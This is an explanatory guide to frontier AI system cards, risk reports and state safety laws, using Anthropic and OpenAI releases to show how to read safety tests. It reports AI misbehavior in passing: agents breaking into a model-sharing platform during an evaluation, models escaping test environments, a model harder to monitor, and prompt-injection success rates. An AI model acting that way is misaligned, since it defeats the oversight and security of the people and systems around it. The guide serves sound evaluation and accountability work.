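# Safety evaluations in frontier AI model releases: what they contain and what an outside reader can learn

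## What system cards and risk reports are, and who requires them

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. In it, the developer explains how it tested the model, mostly for safety, which protections it built around the model, and why it considers the release acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card", while Google calls its version a "model card". A typical recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released on July 24, 2026. Its roughly 193 pages cover subjects from biological weapons and hacking to the model's honesty and its scores on office work.

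Most of the safety conclusions in a system card depend on two other documents by the same developer, the safety framework and the risk report. Outsiders test or dispute parts of all three.

### How the documents fit together

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for severe risks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Such policies center on thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a model requires stronger protections.

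Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known types of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a project to make new kinds of weapons would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it applies protections such as real-time filters and controls against theft of the model. It judged that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2.

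Test results for each model go into two documents. The system card comes out with the model and covers only that model. In the risk report, which comes out periodically, the developer argues how much risk all its models pose together, given the threats it foresees and the protections it has in place. Anthropic writes the risk section of each system card largely as an update to the risk report, which contains the full argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a discussion of what changes if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills.

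As a result, the reasons for a system card's conclusions are often in other documents. Anthropic puts the CB-1 risk from Opus 5 at low but not negligible, and refers to the risk report for the reasons. Its assessment of alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) relies on an earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model from June 2026. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 poses very low risk because Fable 5 did and Opus 5 shows nothing newly concerning. Any error in the earlier assessment therefore carries over to the later one. The wording can also change between documents. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic called the risk "low" rather than "very low".

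Outside review takes two forms. An organization can test the model before release, with the developer reporting the results in the system card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 this way, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Reviewers can also read the developer's written argument, usually the risk report, and publish their own judgment of it.

### From two pages to three hundred

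The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers attach a page or two to each trained model, describing its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. They were concerned that a face-analysis model, for example, might work well on average but badly for some groups. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, had a different purpose and was about 60 pages long. It described what outside experts found when OpenAI asked them to try to get dangerous help from the model, and what OpenAI had done in response.

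System cards have grown since then, as Anthropic's show. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which tests for deception, sabotage and similar conduct by the model itself. Alignment assessments have accounted for much of the added length.

| Card | Date | Pages | Pages of alignment assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
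| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 124 | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | about 193 | 41 |

The alignment assessment in the Fable 5 card is nearly as long as the whole Opus 4 card. The drop in July is partly due to policy. Anthropic may leave out its most laborious investigations for a model that does not advance the frontier, and for Opus 5 it ran only automated tests of biological risk, without trials with human participants.

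The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic published for a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected wrong scores in the Opus 4 card in September 2025, more than three months after release. Two days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards and rewrote the passages about it. So anyone who quotes a card should check the changelog at the front and note the date of the version.

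### Terms for the tests

A test result belongs to a particular version of a model, under particular conditions. Five terms describe these.

A *snapshot* is a version of the model saved at one point in training, and it may differ from the version customers get. A *helpful-only version* is trained without refusals. Developers use it because a refusal can hide an ability. A model that refuses to design a virus scores zero even if it could design one. Most results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. For the biological tests, however, Anthropic ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. Those scores estimate the most the model can do, and may come from versions that customers can't use.

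*Safeguards* are the measures meant to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), rules on who gets access, and monitoring. Their effect can be large. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. When one of them triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about level with it. A reader who overlooks which configuration a table covers can misjudge the capabilities available to the public.

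*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through their choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and number of tries. In one biology test in the Opus 5 card, different elicitation changed how the same two models compared. The task was to predict how well RNA sequences would perform in an unnamed experiment, and to design better ones. With two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens (small pieces of text), Opus 5 typically predicted better than Mythos 5. When Anthropic gave both models eight graded reports from earlier attempts, 24 hours and two million tokens, Opus 5 fell slightly behind on every measure but one.

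A *harness* is the software that runs a model through a test and gives it tools. For Opus 4, Anthropic used an offensive hacking harness, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, to direct attacks across networks of 25 to 50 machines. Even an ordinary harness involves choices that affect a score. On one public coding test, Anthropic removed a task that did not work on its systems and ten checks that failed at random, and disclosed this on the last page of the Mythos Preview card. The changes look reasonable, but another company's score on the same test may be based on slightly different tasks and checks.

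### What the law requires

Three US states have frontier AI laws, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. That law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

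- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to a crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Much of a typical card, such as tests of political bias, has nothing to do with this definition.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information can serve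 as the report. The statute doesn't require any particular test, threshold or level of detail, so most of a 200-page system card is voluntary.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. Developers also don't need to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties.

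Reports of critical safety incidents are confidential too. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

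A developer may redact material where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This duty to explain covers only redactions. Apart from the required summaries, the text does not require a developer to list tests that it ran but left out of the card.

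SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its rules on publication and redaction follow California's almost word for word, except that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers send the internal-use summaries to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests, as in California. The Senate's amended text also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their main owners and contact persons, before they develop or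 operate a frontier model in the state.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on auditors' access and publication of the results, internal-use risk summaries for the state, and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for specified information. Auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). As in California, a system card can serve as the transparency report, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

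California came close to adopting the same rule. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
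| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois law's staggered start. The law firm expects the three laws to work as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in every state.

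The European Union relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model the chapter covers, and they notify it of serious incidents. They publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

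Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with both California's requirements and the EU Code. Someone checking whether the company has kept its legal commitments should start with that document rather than the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Who reads them, and for what decisions

The people who decide on a release use a fuller account than the public card. For Opus 4, one Anthropic team wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities and a second team criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided which level of protection the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, also received the report. Anthropic promised the US and UK government AI institutes a "minimally redacted" copy.

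A state attorney general can use a system card as evidence, comparing what a company reports about a release with what its framework promised, and can sue if the company fell short. Employees who work on these risks can make the same comparison with inside knowledge, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation for reporting a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause.

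Business customers have narrower questions. A company that wants a model to browse the web, for instance, will check how often hidden instructions on a web page can hijack it. Developers also use their own cards. Anthropic planned to use the Mythos Preview findings when releasing later models and designing their safeguards. Researchers, journalists and legislators mostly have to work from the published text.

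## What a 200-page card contains and how to spot what is missing

Anthropic's cards follow a stable order, so a reader who knows one can quickly navigate the next. The Opus 5 card of July 2026 has seven main parts after an executive summary and a table of contents. Anthropic kept the same parts in its next card, published on September 1, 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these are one model with different safeguards, offered to the public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1.

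| Part | Main question | Pages in the July card | Length | Length in the September card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework evaluations | Does the model reach a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy? | 12–34 | 23 | 31 |
| Cyber | How well can it find and exploit software flaws, and do the safeguards stop misuse? | 35–50 | 16 | 14 |
| Refusals and user wellbeing | Does it refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and respond well to people in distress? | 51–67 | 17 | 18 |
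| Agent safety | Will it do harmful jobs when it has tools, and can hidden instructions hijack it? | 68–77 | 10 | 13 |
| Alignment | Does it deceive people, cheat, evade oversight or cooperate with misuse? | 78–118 | 41 | 49 |
| Model welfare | How does it describe its own circumstances, and does it show signs of distress? | 119–147 | 29 | 27 |
| Capabilities | How good is it at coding, mathematics, research and office work? | 148–190 | 43 | 40 |

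The first five parts contain the safety tests in the narrow sense. They fill 107 of about 193 pages in the July card and 125 of about 210 in the September card. The longest part of the July card covers capabilities and consists largely of benchmark scores.

Page counts are a poor guide to how thoroughly a developer tested something. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet at hacking, but the card's cyber section is two pages shorter than in the previous card.

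Related material can also be far apart. The July card has results from the UK AI Security Institute in both the cyber part (from page 43) and the alignment part (from page 103). Tests of protein design and laboratory protocols are near the end, under capabilities, although similar skills matter for biological risk. Searching the file for a name or subject is safer than relying on the headings.

### The pages behind the release decision

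Most of the reasoning behind the release of Opus 5 is on nine pages of the card. Pages 13 to 15 give Anthropic's verdict for each threshold in its policy. Pages 25 to 27 explain the verdict on new kinds of biological weapons, and pages 32 to 34 cover automated AI research and the risk from the model's own misalignment.

These pages are worth reading before the test results because they show which results counted. In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, because Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work on long, open-ended projects. On AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with Opus 5, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The card also has a table of scores on research tasks, but Anthropic's verdict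 no longer depends on them. Opus 5 passes the human-level thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the scores can no longer show that a model falls short.

The July card has no comparable verdict on hacking. Anthropic places Opus 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in skill and gives it safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. In the September card, Anthropic also compares Mythos 5.1 with two tiers from its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2.

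The framework also has two tiers for manipulation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the Tier 2 range on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated users rather than people. The hacking verdict is on page 45 and the manipulation verdict is on pages 79 to 81, so someone who reads only the framework part will miss both.

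### Other developers and late cards

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead published a system card on a website for deployment safety and a separate, overlapping safety overview on its main site. Both say that OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

The overview also compares Astra favorably with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol. But OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning a monitor can less easily detect misbehavior from what Astra writes and does. This complicates the comparison, because a model can receive fewer flags either by behaving better or by being harder to monitor.

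Announcements before a release can give readers specific things to look for in the card. In a post about its preparations for Astra, OpenAI promised to include details of its safety, security and alignment tests in the card at launch. It also claimed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during a security evaluation. Readers can check whether the card describes the tests behind that claim.

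Developers sometimes publish a card well after the model, or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The company had called the release experimental and planned to publish a card once the model was generally available. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

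California's SB 53 has since made such gaps harder to justify. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, so calling a public release experimental would be a weak defense. OpenAI's explanation could still justify a gap for a model trained with less computing power than the law's cutoff.

### Comparing a card with the previous one

A table of contents lists only what a developer chose to include. The previous card is the best guide to what it might have left out. The comparison takes four steps:

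1. Put the two tables of contents side by side and mark every heading that appears in only one.
2. Search the newer card for the name of each missing test. The developer may have moved the test, renamed it or explained why it stopped using it.
3. For tests in both cards, compare the descriptions, the thresholds and the scores of any model that appears in both.
4. Find out which version of the model the developer tested.

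The July and September cards show why each step matters, but they also show a limit of the method. Of the two models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, only Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable at release, and Anthropic's policy allows less testing for models behind the frontier. It therefore also helps to look at the last card for a model of the same class.

### Tests that disappeared

Anthropic explained several removals. In the July card, it dropped a hacking test called CyberGym and replaced an older prompt-injection test because the best models score at or near the maximum on both. For the September card, Anthropic ran none of the AI research tasks. It also said it would drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

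Anthropic removed two other items from the cyber part without explanation. One is CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, in which a model must carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges and Mythos 5 47.0%. Those scores left plenty of room to measure a stronger model, so the reason Anthropic gave for dropping CyberGym would be hard to apply here.

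The other is the hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran Opus 5 through three simulated attacks on networks. The institute found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic's own tests put Opus 5 behind. The September card still names the institute, but in a list of partners behind a prompt-injection benchmark. The institute's section on alignment testing is gone too. The institute may not have tested Mythos 5.1, or its results may not have reached the card.

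All four hacking tests in the September card measure whether the model can find or exploit flaws in software. None has the model carry out a whole attack on a network, which is close to how Anthropic defines Tier 2. The card therefore contains no direct test to support Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 remains in Tier 1.

The honesty tests also changed. The July card has sections on overconfidence, "lazy investigation" and whether the model uncritically reports flawed results. The honesty section of the September card has none of these, and instead covers whether the model grades Claude's work too kindly and whether it admits to copying a leaked answer. The loss of the overconfidence test is unfortunate because Anthropic reported in the July summary a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the September card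 that Mythos 5.1 often states easily checked guesses as facts, but gives no rate that a reader could compare.

Promises to add results later are easy to overlook. Earlier cards reported on a live bug bounty, in which outsiders tried to hijack the newest model with hidden instructions. In a July footnote, Anthropic wrote that the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up and promised to add the results. The September card's section on prompt injection has no bounty results for either model.

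### Tests that Anthropic added

The largest addition is in biology and chemistry. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate how useful it was. In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists planned a defense against an engineered crop disease, working with experts in using language models. Some of Anthropic's own science fellows also took part in this kind of testing for the first time.

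Some of the biologists had already tested Mythos 5 and could compare the two models. Anthropic skipped tests with people for Opus 5, so a reader who compared only the July and September cards might think such tests were new.

Anthropic also replaced its old evidence on AI research. A new internal test, CoBench, gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5. METR, an independent evaluator, contributed an assessment of the model's research skills.

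Other additions followed incidents. Outside evaluators had found Claude models getting into places they should not have reached during tests, which Anthropic's internal tests had missed. Anthropic responded by measuring how often a model tries to break out of its test environment. It also published a list of seven possible blind spots in its automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model puts another through many simulated situations. The blind spots include very long tasks, work alongside other AI models, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that the model cannot complete without breaking the rules. The list is a good place to start looking for what the alignment part does not cover.

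The page where a Claude model reviews the alignment part of the card is also useful. For the September card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but noted some omissions, including two observations that Anthropic had grouped internally with an incident described in the card. Anthropic replied that both came from outside partners, that it needed permission to describe them, and that it considered them less concerning than the published incident. The reviewer's approval carries limited weight because it is Anthropic's own model, but the omissions it names are specific.

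### Tests that changed

A test can keep its name while its content or scoring changes. The easiest way to notice is to look up the same model in both cards. Opus 5 has different scores in July and September on several tests:

| Test | Opus 5 in July | Opus 5 in September | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing malicious coding requests | 89.0% | 83.6% | Unspecified "evaluation updates" |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.55 | Settings for newer models |
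| Hidden instructions succeed within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks; some requests go to an older model |
| Attacks on coding agents, share of attempts that succeed (with thinking) | 0.56% | 2.68% | Some requests go to an older model |
| Anthropic's capability index | 162.1 | 160.73 | New calculation with more data |

These changes can reverse a comparison. In July, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the virology questions by 0.59 to 0.56. With the updated test, Mythos 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, which is a reason not to read much into the original ranking.

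The capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, is also easy to misread across cards because Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds data. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, just below the 162.1 that Opus 5 scored in July, but within the September card Mythos 5.1 is slightly ahead. Both gaps are well within the margins of error. A reader can reliably compare scores from two cards only if the developer confirms that the test is the same.

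Both success rates for hidden instructions rose, probably for different reasons. In September, the testers left on the classifiers that hand some requests to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's products do. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. That probably explains much of the rise there, since Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack in the July version. On the 15-attempt benchmark, Anthropic found that handing over requests did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to hijack, so the new scenarios and attacks more likely caused the rise. The September figures are closer to what customers get, but they are a weaker measure of Opus 5 itself.

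The September card also corrects an error in the July results. Gray Swan, the security company whose automated attacker Anthropic uses, had labeled some runs "without thinking" although the model was reasoning before it answered. The corrected success rate for attacks on Opus 5 without thinking is 3.61%, up from 0.41% in July, though part of the rise may come from the switch to Opus 4.8. Someone who reads only the July card would not learn of the mistake.

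Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking. A filter that looks for hidden instructions cut this to 18.21%. Anthropic considers the test far easier for attackers than real conditions, because the attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it is tested on. Even so, the July score of 0.56% clearly depended on the attacker Gray Swan used then.

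Changes in thresholds are harder to find, because they may be in a single sentence. For the DNA screening test, Anthropic set the "high concern" level in July at getting past every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it changed the level to meeting all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. As written, the September level is much harder to reach. Anthropic does not mention the change, and the new wording may only describe the existing grading more exactly.

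The most important change is that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" in July to "low" in September, following its August risk report. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking evaluations, though it thought its earlier arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The new rating covers Anthropic's models in general, so the July card is out of date on this point even for Opus 5.

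### Which version Anthropic tested

Most results in the July card come from the final snapshot, but the exceptions are scattered throughout it. The AI research tests, the UK institute's hacking tests and the attempts to break the hacking safeguards all used earlier snapshots. Anthropic considers the results representative for the research tests and the safeguards, but gives no such assurance for the institute's tests.

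One exception is directly relevant to the release decision. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on a long biology project by having each model plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other. These results support the verdict that Opus 5 is less useful for making new biological weapons, but the Opus 5 results come from only two runs of an unreleased version. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale.

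The September card contradicts itself about which version of the model was tested. On page 15, Anthropic says it ran all the framework evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, which the human testers generally used too. The more specific statement is probably correct.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its second biological threshold because testers found weaknesses such as poor judgment and a lack of new ideas. It suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the version they tested than in the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the assessment.

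## How to read a dangerous-capability result

Anthropic used a chain of reasoning, not a single score, to conclude that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the company's second biological threshold. Developers reach most verdicts on dangerous capabilities (abilities that could help someone cause severe harm) this way. The developer describes a threat, such as a small group making a known virus. It chooses a task that represents part of the threat, tries to get the model's best performance and compares the result with what people can do. It also decides what level of performance would be worrying. Finally, it judges what all the results mean together.

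A mistake at any step can undermine the verdict, so each step deserves its own question:

| Step | What to ask | How a weakness shows |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would cause the harm, and what stops them now? | The tests cover knowledge, but the main obstacle is laboratory skill |
| Test task | How close is the task to that obstacle? | Short questions with clear answers stand in for months of work |
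| Elicitation | Could a determined user get more out of the model? | Few attempts, a small budget, refusals or broken tools |
| Human baseline | Who were the people, and what time and tools did they have? | No human score, or people who worked under different conditions |
| Threshold | Which result would have changed the verdict? | The model passes the published cut-offs and the verdict stays the same |
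| Judgment | Which evidence decided the matter, and who can check it? | The decisive evidence is private or consists of a few anecdotes |

Most of these tests are better at ruling out a danger than at showing that it exists. A model that lacks a skill required for a weapons project cannot carry out the project alone, but having that skill removes only one obstacle. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it, and a high score leaves open whether the model is dangerous. Recent models score high on most of the older tests, so developers now rely heavily on judgment.

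### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic training who want a known type of weapon, while CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new type but lacks a rare specialist. A model can teach beginners very well and still be unable to replace that specialist.

Anthropic ran five automated tests on Opus 5 and published a cut-off for each:

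| Test | Relevant to | Cut-off | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus (two long tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |
| Modeling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Passed |
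| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than an existing protein model | Passed |

Opus 5 passed every cut-off except the one for DNA screening, but Anthropic still concluded that it does not reach CB-2. The cut-offs mark what Anthropic calls "notable capability", a lower bar than the thresholds in its policy. A reader who sees that a model "exceeded the benchmark" should check whether Anthropic means a cut-off or a policy threshold.

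The CB-1 results had little influence on the release, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. Once the matching protections are in place, Anthropic considers it less important to determine exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold. One of the scores was also so close to the cut-off, 0.802 against 0.80, that another run could easily have fallen below it.

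The human baselines vary in quality. The experts averaged only 0.221 on the virology questions, so the questions are hard even for specialists, and Opus 5 scored far higher. But the test is multiple-choice and measures knowledge rather than laboratory skill. The virus-shell test has no human baseline. A model passes it by using its knowledge of biology to make better predictions than a basic use of ESM-2, an existing protein model.

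The RNA test has the best baseline. Its 57 participants came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and they had two to three hours. The sequences are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. The model had a budget of a million tokens. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $40 for a million output tokens. The well-funded team in the CB-2 threat model could easily spend a hundred times as much, so the test may understate what the model could do for such a team.

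Anthropic gives a different reason for not relying on these tests. The tests are short and well defined, while developing a new weapon would take long, open-ended work whose results are hard to check. That is why the unfinished protein-design projects counted against Opus 5 despite its good scores.

For the stronger Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had experts rate the model's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The CB-2 threshold concerns replacing world-leading specialists, so a 4 is the rating closest to it. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

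These panels are small. Two of the chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The disagreement could come from the experts' specialties, their skill at prompting or the scenarios they chose, and there are too few ratings to tell which. The experts also rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves, so that rating reflects their own knowledge as well as the model's.

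The crop disease exercise is the strongest evidence in the other direction. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. After 16 hours of work with the model, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, agreed that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

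That finding is close to the question behind CB-2, although it concerns ordinary specialists rather than world-leading ones and comes from only five teams. Anthropic based its verdict instead on weaknesses that the testers reported. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted users' weak assumptions, sometimes misrepresented published findings and made plans that ignored practical limits. Anthropic adds that better prompts and harnesses partly fix these problems, though the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain. The verdict therefore also depends on elicitation, and some of the reasons for it would weaken if an outside team found a much better way to use the model.

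The definition of CB-2 has also changed. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on updated thresholds for both new weapons and AI research, and the July card for Opus 5 already uses the current wording for weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts and excludes other ways of helping, such as greatly speeding up a team that already has its experts. Anyone comparing CB-2 verdicts across 2026 should first check that they use the same definition.

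### A worked example: Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it does not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's main results from human participants. Participants had 16 hours for a task in a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

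Thirteen of 16 is 81%, but with so few people the true share could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a common way to estimate the range. With *p* as the observed share (0.8125), *n* as the number of people (16) and *z* as 1.96 for a 95% interval, the calculation is:

- center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.752
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.182

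The interval runs from about 57% to 93%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the participants as independent, but people who work in teams influence each other's impressions.

In the September exercise on crop disease, 7 of 9 participants had given a similar answer about Mythos 5.1. That is 78%, with an interval from about 45% to 94%. The two results would therefore be no evidence that the newer model made a bigger difference, even if the tasks had been the same.

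The fact that the participants gave an opinion about speed matters more than the interval. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. So the graders thought people could do the work without the model, only more slowly. Saving a team two or three weeks is valuable, but it is different from replacing a specialist the team could not find. Even to measure the time saved directly, testers would need a comparison group that does the same task without the model.

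The feasibility scores are the main evidence against CB-2. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10, which suggests that the teams' plans had serious gaps. These scores are not comparable to the feasibility ratings in the September card, which run from 0 to 3, where a 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan largely as written.

The low scores may also have causes other than the model's limits. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that the teams had significant problems with products and tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. A well-organized attacker might fix such problems. Anthropic also reports weaknesses in the model itself, which overestimates how new its ideas are and cites papers with little relevance.

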